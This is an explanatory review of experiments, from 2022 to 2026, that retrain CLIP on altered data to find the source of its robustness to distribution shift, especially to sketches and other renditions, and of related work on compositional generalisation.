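OpenAI changed several things at once when it built CLIP. The training set was about 300 times the size of ImageNet, the images came from all over the web, captions replaced class labels, and the loss was contrastive. Researchers can't tell from the finished model which of these changes made it robust, so they have to retrain CLIP with one of them altered. This is expensive, so they have mostly used smaller encoders and much less data than OpenAI did.

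Four studies from 2022 to 2024 retrained CLIP on altered data, each later one taking up a question the previous one had left open. They agree that robustness depends heavily on the choice of training images, but they seem to disagree about whether CLIP must see drawings in training to recognise them later.

### Five candidate causes

In 2022, Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the distribution of its images, the captions, the text prompts that turn CLIP into a zero-shot classifier, and the contrastive loss.

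They could disregard dataset size because of earlier work. When Taori and colleagues, among others, trained models on random subsets of a dataset, accuracy fell on both the standard and shifted tests, and the models stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies. More images from the same source improve a model's accuracy without giving it effective robustness.

The effect of captions is harder to test, because a dataset with captions usually differs from a labelled one in its images as well. To get labels and captions for the same images, Fang and colleagues recovered the Flickr text of 463,622 ImageNet photographs and called the resulting dataset ImageNet-Captions. They started from the 14.2 million image addresses in an old release of the full ImageNet collection and kept the 642,147 that pointed to Flickr and belonged to the 1,000 standard classes. They then used a duplicate detector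 to pick out the images in the standard training set.

They then trained the same image encoder, a version of ResNet-50, in two ways. One model learned from the captions with CLIP's contrastive loss, and the other was an ordinary classifier that learned from the labels. The labels worked much better, with 48.7% accuracy on ImageNet against 31.5%. A fair comparison of robustness needs models with similar standard accuracy, and Fang and colleagues also trained classifiers on random fractions of the images, which makes one possible:

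| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Captions, all the images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Labels, 40% of the images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |

On ImageNet, the caption model's accuracy is about halfway between those of the two classifiers. The midpoints between the classifiers' scores on the other tests are about 25.3% on ImageNet-V2, 11.9% on ImageNet-R, 4.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 6.9% on ObjectNet. The caption model scores about a point below the midpoint on the first three and about two points above it on ObjectNet. These differences are far smaller than the gains of 35 points and more that OpenAI reported in 2021. Fang and colleagues also gave the model OpenAI's trained text encoder and kept it frozen. This raised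 ImageNet accuracy to 38.3%, but the model was no more robust relative to its accuracy than before.

All these models are very bad at sketches, so ImageNet-Captions is weak evidence about renditions. The experiment with YFCC-15M is more informative, because CLIP models trained on that dataset do have effective robustness. Fang and colleagues started with an encoder trained on the YFCC images without any text. They trained it with SimCLR, which is contrastive like CLIP but pairs two altered copies of one image instead of an image and a caption. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, kept the 1.7 million images whose captions matched exactly one class, and fine-tuned the encoder on those as labelled data.

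The resulting classifier reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the YFCC captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness. The classifier still depended on text because its labels came from captions, but it had no text encoder and used only about 11% of the image-caption pairs for its labels.

The prompt experiments covered more than a hundred combinations of class names and templates, including templates made of random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing a model's predictions with random guesses has the same effect, because random guessing is equally inaccurate on the original and shifted test sets.

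Several image-only contrastive methods trained on ImageNet had little or no effective robustness, which is evidence against the contrastive loss as the cause of CLIP's robustness. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, did somewhat better than these methods but was still far behind CLIP. Fang and colleagues did not determine why.

The remaining explanation is the training distribution. Models trained on YFCC were consistently more robust than models trained on ImageNet, with or without a text encoder. This is good evidence that the images matter, although later experiments by Xue and colleagues suggest that captions also contribute. It is much weaker evidence that diversity is responsible. Fang and colleagues call the better distribution "diverse", but YFCC differs from ImageNet in many ways, and they did not vary diversity separately.

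### Mixing data sources

If diversity itself made CLIP robust, training on a mixture of sources should produce a more robust model than training on any one of them. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity*. They trained CLIP models with ResNet-50 image encoders on six public sources and measured effective robustness on four shifted versions of ImageNet.

| Source | Pairs used | Where the pairs come from | Stands out on |
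|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC-15M | 15 million | Flickr | – |
| LAION sample | 15 million | Web pages | ImageNet-R |
| CC12M | 12 million | Web pages | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | 12 million | 350 Reddit forums, mostly photographs | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock | 15 million | Stock image agency | ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch |
| WIT | 5 million | Wikipedia | – |

On ImageNet-V2, models from all six sources lay on the same line. On the other tests, the sources differed a lot, and none was best on all of them. Wikipedia, though carefully curated, did not necessarily beat sources with minimal filtering.

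Nguyen and colleagues then combined YFCC and LAION, taking 7.5 million pairs from each to keep the total at 15 million. The line for the mixed models lay between the lines for the two sources and moved smoothly from one to the other as they varied the proportions. Using all 30 million pairs did not change the line. On any given test, the mixture was therefore less robust than the better of its two sources.

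This result concerns effective robustness. A larger mixture may still be the better choice for raw accuracy, because adding data moves a model up the line that relates its accuracy on the original distribution to its accuracy on shifted ones. Its score on sketches can therefore rise even if the line is lower. The experiment shows that a model trained on two sources doesn't simply acquire the strengths of both.

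Their theory gives a simple reason why this might happen. Suppose there are two classes, each source of data has a direction θ that separates them, and the trained classifier is a linear one that recovers this direction with some noise. Plot accuracy on the probit scale, which resembles the logit scale but uses the normal distribution. All the models trained on one source then lie on a line through the point for random guessing, with slope

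$$\frac{\cos(\theta_{\text{shifted}},\theta)\;r_{\text{shifted}}}{\cos(\theta_{\text{standard}},\theta)\;r_{\text{standard}}}$$

where r measures how cleanly the classes separate in each test set. The amount of training data affects both accuracies by the same factor on this scale, so it cancels. Only a change in the direction θ changes the slope.

Training on a mixture of sources gives the weighted average of their directions. For example, two sources might have direction vectors of equal length, both with a cosine of 0.8 with the standard test. Their cosines with the shifted test might be 0.4 for source A and 0.6 for source B. If r is the same for both tests, the slopes are 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, and an equal mixture has a slope of (0.4 + 0.6)/(0.8 + 0.8), or 0.625. At 84.1% accuracy on the standard test, accuracy on the shifted test is then 69.1% for source A, 77.3% for source B, and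 73.4% for the mixture.

A linear classifier has only one direction, so it can only average. A deep network could in principle learn some features for photographs and others for drawings, and use whichever suit the image. The theorem doesn't rule this out for CLIP, but the experiments found the same averaging. Nguyen and colleagues also combined the outputs of a model trained on YFCC and a model trained on LAION, with equal weights. The combination fell on the same line as a single model trained on both sources. Researchers can therefore use such combinations to predict the robustness of a new mixture without training a model on it.

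Each of the six sources contains many kinds of image, so these results don't show which images help. Shutterstock's advantage on ImageNet-Sketch could be due to the illustrations that stock agencies sell alongside photographs. Testing such an explanation requires removing particular images from a dataset and leaving the rest unchanged.

### Removing the images closest to the test

In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked whether CLIP does well on tests such as ImageNet-Sketch because its training data contain images very similar to the test images. They used LAION-200M, a deduplicated version of LAION-400M; CLIP performs almost as well when trained on it as when trained on the original. They measured similarity by the cosine between two images' embeddings in an existing CLIP model. This measure reflects both content and style, so a pencil drawing of a dog counts as closest to other pencil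 drawings of dogs.

By this measure, similarity to the training data strongly predicts accuracy. A LAION-trained model correctly classified 69% of the ImageNet-Sketch images that had a duplicate in the training data, but only 35% of those whose closest training image had a similarity of about 0.38. This correlation doesn't show that similarity causes the higher accuracy, because a sketch unlike anything on the web may also be harder to recognise. Retraining avoids this problem. Removing the 50 to 150 million training images most similar to the test set reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number at random.

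Removing the images least like ImageNet's did little harm. This led to a "core set" of 100 million images chosen for their closeness to six ImageNet test sets. A model trained on it averaged 50.7% over those tests, the same as one trained on all of LAION-200M, compared with 43.7% for a model trained on 100 million images from a general deduplication method. The core set is a research tool, since its makers used the tests to choose the images. On MNIST and SVHN, two tests of digit recognition, the effect reversed in several cases, and removing the images least like ImageNet's lowered accuracy.

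Removing 50 million images or more is a blunt way to test for near-copies, because it takes out a large share of everything that resembles ImageNet. The main experiment used a finer rule, with ImageNet's own training set as the yardstick. For each test image t, find its greatest similarity to any ImageNet training image z. Then remove every LAION image x that is more similar to t than that:

$$\text{remove }x\quad\text{if}\quad s(t,x)>\max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}}s(t,z)\quad\text{for any test image }t$$

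The researchers removed every LAION image that was more similar to a test image than that test image's nearest neighbour in ImageNet. For example, if a test sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.60 to its nearest neighbour in ImageNet, and LAION contains three other dog sketches with similarities of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55, the rule removes the first two. It keeps the third unless that sketch is too close to another test image. Before pruning, LAION-200M contained a closer match than ImageNet for 97% of the ImageNet-Sketch images. The researchers also added ImageNet's training images to LAION, with captions of the form "a photo of a" followed by the class name. After pruning, each test image's nearest neighbour in the combined set was therefore exactly as close as its nearest neighbour in ImageNet.

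| Training set | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M plus ImageNet | 0 | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% |
| Pruned for all six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% |

Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch cost the model 5.4 points on sketches. Ordinary ImageNet models with 68.34% accuracy on the standard test would score only about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the pruned model's effective robustness is

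$$\rho\approx 44.78-14\approx 31\text{ points}$$

Before pruning, the advantage was about 36 points, since the baseline hardly changes (68.34% versus 68.66%). The 8.3 million images therefore accounted for roughly 15% of it. Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch had almost the same effect when Mayilvahanan and colleagues left ImageNet's images out of the training set, lowering accuracy on sketches from 48.61% to 43.22%.

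The researchers measured similarity with a CLIP model and say they can't guarantee that it found every similar image. A second, larger CLIP model gave broadly the same nearest-neighbour similarities, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.93 depending on the test set. Both models may make the same errors, but the shared error would have to be very large to account for most of a 31-point advantage.

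Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP learns more general features from the scale and diversity of its data. The experiment supports only part of this, because it shows that CLIP doesn't need images closer to the test images than ImageNet's but leaves open what the model uses instead. The model may be using the many sketches just below the similarity cut-off. The cut-off equalises only the distance to the nearest neighbour, so the number of fairly close neighbours can still differ enormously. LAION contained almost 8.9 million images whose similarity to an ImageNet-Sketch image was between 90% and 100% of the cut-off, compared with about 131,000 in ImageNet. The researchers also noted that sketches of other animals and objects remained in the training data.

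### Removing a whole style

In their 2024 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted the renditions left after the earlier experiment's pruning. They used the training set from the last row of the table above, without the added ImageNet images. At least 6.4% of its 187 million images, or about 12 million, were clear renditions. LAION-200M had contained about 16 million, so the pruning had removed only about a quarter of them, and the remaining training data still included many drawings.

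To remove the style itself, they used the same style classifiers that they had used to estimate LAION's share of renditions. They had trained these on 13,000 of their hand-labelled images and kept the rest to tune and check them. For photographs they chose a fine-tuned CLIP model, and for renditions a different classifier that performed better on those. They applied the strict threshold, at which 98% of the images a classifier accepted in a validation set belonged to the class. At this threshold the classifiers missed more than half of the images that did belong, but with 200 million to choose from, enough remained.

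The two new datasets were LAION-Natural, with 57 million natural images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. The researchers cleaned the test sets in the same way, because photographs in a "sketch" test inflate the score of a model trained on photographs. This reduced ImageNet-Sketch from about 50,900 images to 34,600 and ImageNet-R from 30,000 to 15,800.

They then trained CLIP models from scratch on LAION-Natural, on a random sample of LAION-200M of the same size, and on two versions of LAION-Mix, in which renditions replace some of the natural images. The table gives average accuracy over the cleaned test sets:

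| Training set (57 million images each) | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| LAION-Mix, 13 million renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| LAION-Mix, 16 million renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99% | 39.58% |

The model trained without renditions was 45% as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample. It was slightly better on natural images, so generally poor training doesn't explain its low accuracy on renditions. The gap was smaller on the original, uncleaned tests, where the two models scored 21.98% and 40.66% respectively, so the cleaning was worthwhile.

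The random sample contains many ambiguous images, such as photographs of objects with cartoons printed on them. LAION-Natural excludes most of these as well as the clear renditions, so either group could explain the difference in accuracy between the two datasets. LAION-Mix isolates the effect of clear renditions because it adds only those. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions raised accuracy on drawings by 23 points, enough to overtake the random sample, and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. Renditions in the training data are therefore enough to restore the lost accuracy.

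Ambiguous images may help too. The random sample contains an estimated 4.5 to 8 million renditions, well below 13 million, but its score on drawings is only about a point lower than that of LAION-Mix. Either the first few million renditions account for most of the improvement, or the ambiguous images partly make up for the missing renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect that images with elements of both styles are especially useful, but they did not test this.

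They also plotted effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, where models trained on LAION-Natural were much closer to ordinary ImageNet models than to CLIP models trained on LAION-200M. They concluded that web-scale training creates only "the illusion of OOD generalization". The results largely support this conclusion for renditions. But an accuracy of 17.81% is far above chance on tests with up to a thousand classes, so a model trained on photographs learns something that carries over to drawings.

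In a further experiment that supports this, the researchers gradually added renditions to fixed sets of natural images. The more natural images a set contained, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on drawings. Photographs evidently teach features that also help with drawings, but it takes many photographs to help as much as one rendition.

They also looked for the best ratio of renditions to natural images at a fixed total dataset size. The main text gives a range of 1:3 to 1:1, but the caption of the corresponding figure gives 1:1 to 3:1, so only 1:1 falls in both ranges. Either way, the best mixture for performance across both styles contains a far larger share of renditions than LAION does.

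### Why the two pruning results are compatible

The 2023 and 2024 studies reached seemingly contradictory results because they left different data in the training sets. Removing sketches hardly hurt CLIP's performance in one study, while removing renditions more than halved its accuracy on drawings in the other.

For a test sketch of a greyhound, the 2023 rule removes very similar sketches, probably including many of greyhounds in similar poses. It leaves sketches of greyhounds that look rather different, other dogs, horses and teapots, as long as they aren't too close to another test image. A model can still learn from these what pencil lines look like and how they correspond to the shapes of real objects. LAION-Natural contains almost no sketches, so a model trained on it doesn't have this opportunity.

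| | Pruning by similarity (2023) | Pruning by style (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers removed | Images closer to a test image than any in ImageNet | Every image that was not clearly natural |
| Clear renditions left in training | About 12 million, after pruning for all six tests | Almost none |
| Accuracy on renditions, before and after | 50.2% to 44.8% (ImageNet-Sketch) | 39.6% to 17.8% (average of seven cleaned tests) |
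| Relative loss | 11% | 55% |

The two losses come from different tests and training sets, so they can't be compared precisely, but the results are consistent. CLIP can recognise a drawing without having trained on a close match, provided that it has trained on plenty of other drawings. Domain contamination explains most of its performance on renditions, with sample contamination explaining a small part.

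Fang and colleagues were right that the training distribution matters, and we can now say that, for renditions, what matters most is that it includes renditions. This is also a likely reason why Nguyen and colleagues found intermediate robustness when they mixed sources, at least on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. If two sources contain different shares of renditions, a mixture contains an intermediate share and should have intermediate robustness. They did not measure those shares for their six sources, so this remains an inference.

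The 2023 measurement still stands, and it clearly shows that CLIP does not merely look up near-copies of a test image. The 2024 study undermines the broader interpretation that training on a large and diverse dataset had enabled CLIP to handle styles it had not seen.

### How far the result reaches

All the CLIP models trained from scratch in the 2024 study use ViT-B/32, one of the smaller Vision Transformers, with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. A larger or differently designed encoder might generalize further from photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that it would not, citing earlier findings that effective robustness depends on the data and hardly at all on the architecture. However, in 2026 Shabtay and colleagues compared encoders that had the same training on the same captions, and found differences of nearly six points on ImageNet-Sketch. That is much smaller than the 22 points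 at issue here, but too large to dismiss.

The other obvious limit is dataset size. LAION-Natural has 57 million images, a seventh of what OpenAI used, and today's larger datasets contain billions. The best evidence that the result would hold at a larger scale is its stability at smaller ones, although going from 57 million images to several billion is a large extrapolation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained on 4, 16, 30, 45 and 57 million images. At every size, the model trained without renditions was about 40% as accurate as its counterpart on most rendition tests. If a model could eventually learn to recognize drawings from photographs alone, one would expect this figure to rise as the dataset grew, but it did not.

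The style classifier's errors probably make the main finding look weaker than it is. On a separate test set, 95% of the images it accepted as natural were natural, so LAION-Natural may contain a few per cent of ambiguous images or renditions. Without them, accuracy on drawings might have been lower. Two more annotators relabelled that test set, and the majority vote agreed with the original labels for 93% of the images. All the annotators were study authors, so the boundary between the styles is partly their own convention.

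LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition probably contain different objects, because people draw dragons and logos more often than they photograph them, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not balance the classes. Some of the gain from adding renditions may therefore come from extra examples of particular objects rather than from the style. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since accuracy on photographs stayed about the same, but separating the effects of object and style would require controlling both.

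The largest gap in the evidence is what explains CLIP's robustness to shifts other than renditions. On ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, which consist mostly of photographs, a model trained on LAION-Natural was just as robust as one trained on ordinary LAION data. CLIP's advantage on those tests therefore doesn't depend on drawings in the training data. It could reflect real generalisation, or it could come from LAION photographs that already show objects at odd angles and in odd places.

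In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed 266,025 images that were too similar to those in ObjectNet, and CLIP's accuracy on it barely changed, falling from 43.99% to 43.73%. This does not establish that CLIP generalises, because the same kind of pruning also left most of its accuracy on sketches intact, and that accuracy turned out to depend on the many sketches that had not been removed. Repeating the 2024 test for ObjectNet would require removing every photograph with an unusual viewpoint or background. "Unusual" is hard to define, and in 2023 Mayilvahanan and colleagues gave this kind of vagueness as a reason for not attempting such a test. According to the 2024 study, its conclusion should hold for other domains, but its experiments cover only one kind of shift.

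*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) controls for contamination by testing only combinations of concepts that never occur together in the pre-training data. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that models trained only on natural images classified 19.5% of test sketches correctly, compared with 30.1% for models also trained on other styles but never on sketches.

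## Training on controlled mixtures of styles and classes

LAION-Natural has no drawings of any object, so training on it can't test whether a model needs drawings of each object it will later have to recognise in drawings. A model trained on photographs of cats and dogs and sketches of cats might also recognise a sketch of a dog. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by choosing which classes appeared in which styles in the training sets.

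### Four training sets and one test

The natural images came from ImageNet-Captions, with their Flickr text, and from the photographs in DomainNet. DomainNet also supplied its other five styles, including the quick line drawings called Quickdraw. DomainNet has no captions, so the researchers generated them from templates, such as "a sketch depicting a penguin". About half of these captions name the style, and the rest use "image" or "picture" instead.

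They set aside 15 of DomainNet's 345 classes for testing, among them penguin, pizza, saxophone and tractor. With sketches as the test style, they trained CLIP models on four mixtures, and on a fifth that gives an upper bound:

| Training data | Accuracy on sketches of the 15 classes |
|---|---|
| Natural images only | 19.5% |
| All styles except sketches | 30.1% |
| Natural images, plus sketches of the other 330 classes | 19.2% |
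| All styles, but sketches of the other 330 classes only | 28.1% |
| All styles, with sketches of all 345 classes | 44.3% |

Every mixture included natural images of all the classes, and the training sets were similar in size. Every model was evaluated on the same test, with all 345 class names as options, so random guessing would score about 0.3%. The image encoder was a ResNet-50, and each figure is the average of three training runs.

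Adding the other styles raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points even though the model was trained on no DomainNet sketches, an example of domain generalisation. When Kempf and colleagues added the styles one at a time, clip art and paintings improved accuracy on sketches the most, while infographics and Quickdraw drawings had little effect or slightly lowered it. Accuracy on paintings did not improve when the other styles were added (34.1% before, 33.8% after), perhaps because paintings already resemble photographs.

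The best of the four mixtures was about 14 points below the upper bound. The researchers also added sketches of the 15 classes back in stages. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of sketches, and a handful was not enough to close the gap. The upper bound also depends on the mixture. Training on natural images plus sketches of all 345 classes gave 50.3%, probably because sketches then made up more of the training set.

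### Why sketches of other classes did not help

Training on a style for only some classes brought no clear benefit for the remaining classes. When models had seen sketches of 330 classes, accuracy on sketches of the remaining 15 went from 30.1% to 28.1% with the other styles present, and from 19.5% to 19.2% without them. These drops are too small to mean much, given that the reported spreads between runs range from 0.7 to 2.0 points. Accuracy on clip art and on paintings fell by about three points each when the other styles were absent and changed by less than one point when they were present.

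Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to treat every sketch as one of the classes it had seen in sketches. The contrastive loss encourages this shortcut. In the training data, some sketches have "duck" in their captions but none have "penguin", so the model can reduce its loss by lowering the similarity between pencil lines and "penguin".

Suppose a sketch of a penguin gets hypothetical scores of 5 for "penguin" and 3 for "duck" based on shape alone. If the model has learned to subtract 3 from the "penguin" score whenever it detects pencil lines, the scores become 2 and 3, and the model answers "duck". If no sketch in training had shown either bird, the model would subtract 3 from both scores, leaving 2 and 0, and would answer "penguin".

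To test the idea, the researchers replaced the sketches of the 330 classes with ImageNet-Sketch images from classes that were not among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9% with the other styles present, and from 19.2% to 27.1% without them. The model can evidently learn something useful about sketches in general from sketches of unrelated objects.

The replacement also changed the source of the sketches and the range of objects in them, which alone might have helped. A further experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. The researchers kept all the ImageNet-Sketch images and varied how many of the 330 classes also appeared as sketches. With a couple of exceptions, accuracy improved as fewer classes did.

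A zero-shot classifier's accuracy on an unfamiliar combination therefore depends partly on which other classes are on its list of possible answers. The shortcut would cause fewer errors if the list contained only classes that the model had never seen as sketches. But the makers of a general-purpose model can't ensure this, because they don't know which class names its users will choose.

### Shared circuits and the Quickdraw failure

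The clearest failure is on Quickdraw. A model trained on all the other styles and on Quickdraw drawings of 330 classes correctly classified 50.7% of Quickdraw drawings from those classes, but only 1.7% from the other 15 classes. Its training on photographs, paintings and sketches of those 15 classes did not transfer to Quickdraw drawings.

Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the captions caused the low accuracy on unseen classes. Captions that say "quickdraw" or "doodle" reward the model for separating quickdraw images from the rest, and the embeddings of these images did form a separate cluster. When the researchers retrained the model with captions that never named the style, the cluster moved closer to the other images, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell further, to 0.7%. Because more similar final embeddings had not improved accuracy, the researchers then examined the earlier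 layers.

For each style, they averaged the activations in those layers for each class and measured how similar every pair of classes was. They then used centred kernel alignment to compare these similarities between two styles. The score is high if classes that are close together in one style are also close together in the other. Quickdraw had the lowest alignment scores.

Two styles can have similar representations even if the network computes them differently. The researchers therefore also compared circuits, the groups of connected neurons that do most of the work for a particular class in a particular style. They found each circuit in two steps:

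1. They estimated how much the score for the correct class would change if a neuron's output were zero, and kept the most influential 10% of neurons in each layer.
2. For each of these neurons, they found the three earlier neurons with the most influence on it and recorded the connections.

The result is a graph for, say, dogs in Quickdraw, which one can compare with the graph for dogs in clip art. Kempf and colleagues call the resemblance between such graphs mechanistic similarity. One way to measure it is the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either:

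$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 100 neurons that share 40 score 40/160, or 0.25. This score ignores the connections, so the researchers also used the Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel, which repeatedly relabels each neuron according to its neighbours and counts the labels that match. On a scale from 0 to 1, Quickdraw's average similarity to the other styles was 0.218. The other styles averaged 0.268, ranging from 0.246 for infographics to 0.281 for clip art. Quickdraw circuits also shared the fewest neurons with those of other styles.

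On this account, the network develops a largely separate route for Quickdraw drawings. The route works for classes that appeared as Quickdraw drawings in training, but recognizing other classes depends on the parts of the network that learned from photographs, which the route uses too little.

The evidence fits this account but doesn't prove it. The difference in similarity is modest, there are only six styles, and Quickdraw's odd appearance could separately cause both the low similarity and the errors. Forcing the network to share circuits and then measuring accuracy would give more convincing evidence. The shortcut described above may also contribute, but it can't fully explain the errors, because a model trained on every style except Quickdraw still scored only 4.8%.

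Models that generalised better had embeddings with more in common across styles. Kempf and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an embedding as a combination of a small number of features that are easier to interpret. They counted how many of a class's strongest features two styles shared. For models based on CC12M, adding the other styles raised this overlap by 7.1 percentage points for clip art and 4.1 for sketches.

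### The comparison with supervised classifiers

The researchers repeated the experiment with ordinary ResNet-50 classifiers trained on class labels, which helps to show whether captions matter. The table gives accuracy on the 15 held-out classes:

| Training data | Sketches: CLIP | Sketches: supervised | Clip art: CLIP | Clip art: supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 19.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
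| All styles except the tested one | 30.1% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 30.8% |
| Natural images and 330 classes in the tested style | 19.2% | 12.0% | 17.1% | 13.2% |
| All styles, with 330 classes in the tested style | 28.1% | 22.2% | 27.6% | 25.0% |

Kempf and colleagues conclude that CLIP is consistently a little more robust than the supervised classifier, and suggest that rich captions may be the reason. They measure effective robustness, which adjusts for accuracy on natural images. But when the test style is missing from training, the supervised classifier has higher raw accuracy on four of the five styles. Adding other styles to training also improved its accuracy on sketches by 12.4 points, slightly more than CLIP's gain, so a model evidently does not need captions to benefit from a variety of styles.

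CLIP's advantage is clearer with partial exposure to the test style. Adding sketches of 330 classes to training data containing all the other styles lowered the supervised classifier's accuracy by 5.2 points, compared with 2.0 for CLIP. Replacing them with sketches of unrelated classes raised the classifier's accuracy to 30.1%, so the same shortcut affects it, apparently more severely than CLIP. Richer descriptions of the sketches can't explain CLIP's advantage, because their captions contained only a class name and sometimes a style. The style words may have helped by giving CLIP something other than the class names to associate with pencil lines. The two kinds of model also had different training schedules, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

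### Does the contrastive loss separate objects from attributes?

Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024), in *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*, attribute a larger role to CLIP's loss. They studied new combinations of an object and an attribute, such as a material or colour, instead of a class and a style. They paired the 1,000 ImageNet class names with 140 adjectives and used an image generator to make pictures of the combinations.

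They then discarded pictures that people judged wrong, pictures that closely resembled existing training images, and every pair whose two words appeared together in any caption they found in LAION, YFCC and two other large collections. The remaining pictures, about 60,000, form a test called ImageNet-AO.

Many CLIP models did well, although they had to choose from roughly 21,000 pairs. A large model trained on LAION-2B reached 69.9%. These results are good evidence that CLIP can combine a familiar object with a familiar attribute. But the test leaves out any combination that the image generator could not draw, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the pairs are new to OpenAI's own models.

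To explain the results, Abbasi and colleagues appeal to disentanglement, which means that a representation keeps different properties, here object and attribute, in separate parts. Language already does this to some extent by using separate words. They argue that contrastive training passes the separation on to the images, because it increases the mutual information between image and text, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the parts of the image embedding for object and attribute, and let y be the whole text embedding. Then

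$$I(x_1,x_2;y)=\mathbb{E}\big[D\big(p(x_1\mid x_2,y)\,\|\,p(x_1\mid x_2)\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[D\big(p(x_2\mid y)\,\|\,p(x_2)\big)\big]$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term is large if $x_2$ depends on the text. The first is large if $x_1$ adds information about the text that $x_2$ lacks. Abbasi and colleagues infer that the two parts will divide the work, with one representing the object and the other the attribute.

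Maximising mutual information can't by itself separate object from attribute, because mutual information stays the same under any reversible recoding. For example, one could replace $x_1$ and $x_2$ with their sum and difference, which mixes object and attribute completely, without changing the mutual information. If training does separate them, something else must contribute, such as the use of dot products or the way the network learns.

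The experimental evidence is a correlation across models. Models that were more accurate on ImageNet-AO generally had more disentangled embeddings, especially text embeddings. In one test, Abbasi and colleagues found the 100 embedding dimensions that best identified each property of some simple 3D shapes, and counted how many dimensions the properties shared. The count was 2 for a LAION model with 64.6% accuracy on unseen pairs, and 21 for a YFCC model with 12.2% accuracy. But these models also differ in encoder and dataset size, either of which could affect both the accuracy and the number of shared dimensions.

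Another test in the same paper fits less well. The researchers took two pictures that differed only in an object's colour and exchanged dimensions between their embeddings until the model matched each embedding to the other picture's colour. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 needed 5 exchanges and LAION's needed 40, even though LAION's was 12 points more accurate on unseen pairs. Both models were trained with the same kind of loss, so the loss can't explain the difference in accuracy.

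The link between separation and generalisation also appears in models other than CLIP. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) fine-tuned several Vision Transformers, including DINO and MAE, which are pre-trained without captions. Each shape in the fine-tuning images appeared in only two colours, and the models were then tested on new pairings of shape and colour. Models that separated shape from colour more cleanly did better on these new pairings.

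### The geometry of a new combination

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, give a more precise account of the separation a model needs. Suppose an embedding is the sum of a vector for the animal and a vector for the style. The embedding of a dog sketch then follows from the other three combinations:

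$$z_{\text{dog, sketch}}=z_{\text{dog, photo}}+\big(z_{\text{cat, sketch}}-z_{\text{cat, photo}}\big)$$

For example, put a photographed cat at (0, 0) and a photographed dog at (2, 0), and suppose that changing a photograph into a sketch adds (0, 3), so the sketches are at (0, 3) and (2, 3). A classifier trained on the photographs puts its boundary where the first number is 1 and gets both sketches right. If the change added (1.5, 3) instead, the cat sketch would be at (1.5, 3), and the classifier would label it a dog. The change of style needs to be at right angles to the difference between the animals.

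Uselis and colleagues prove that both conditions, addition and right angles, are necessary for a strict form of compositional generalisation. Their proof covers concepts with two values each and linear classifiers trained on fixed embeddings. Strict here means that the classifiers must classify every combination correctly and give the same probabilities whichever permitted sample of combinations they were trained on. With two concepts, a permitted sample is three of the four combinations, such as photographs of cats and dogs plus sketches of cats. The two conditions are also sufficient in this setting.

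Real encoders meet the conditions only partly. Across CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, sums of this kind explained about 40% to 60% of the relevant variation in the embeddings, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Models with higher scores also classified new combinations more accurately. These combinations were new to the linear classifiers, but they may have appeared in the encoders' pre-training data. DINO shows the same pattern without captions or CLIP's loss, so neither is necessary for this structure, though they may strengthen it.

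### From small models to web-scale training

The main strength of Kempf and colleagues' experiments is control. They knew which drawings they had added and could hold the test fixed while changing one part of the mixture, which nobody can do with OpenAI's data. The price was scale, with base datasets of only about 0.5 to 10 million images. They repeated the sketch experiment with two larger collections of web images:

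| Base data | Natural only | All styles except sketches | Natural and 330 sketch classes | All styles and 330 sketch classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Captions | 19.6% | 31.8% | 16.4% | 28.6% |
| CC3M | 31.5% | 35.1% | 30.5% | 33.6% |
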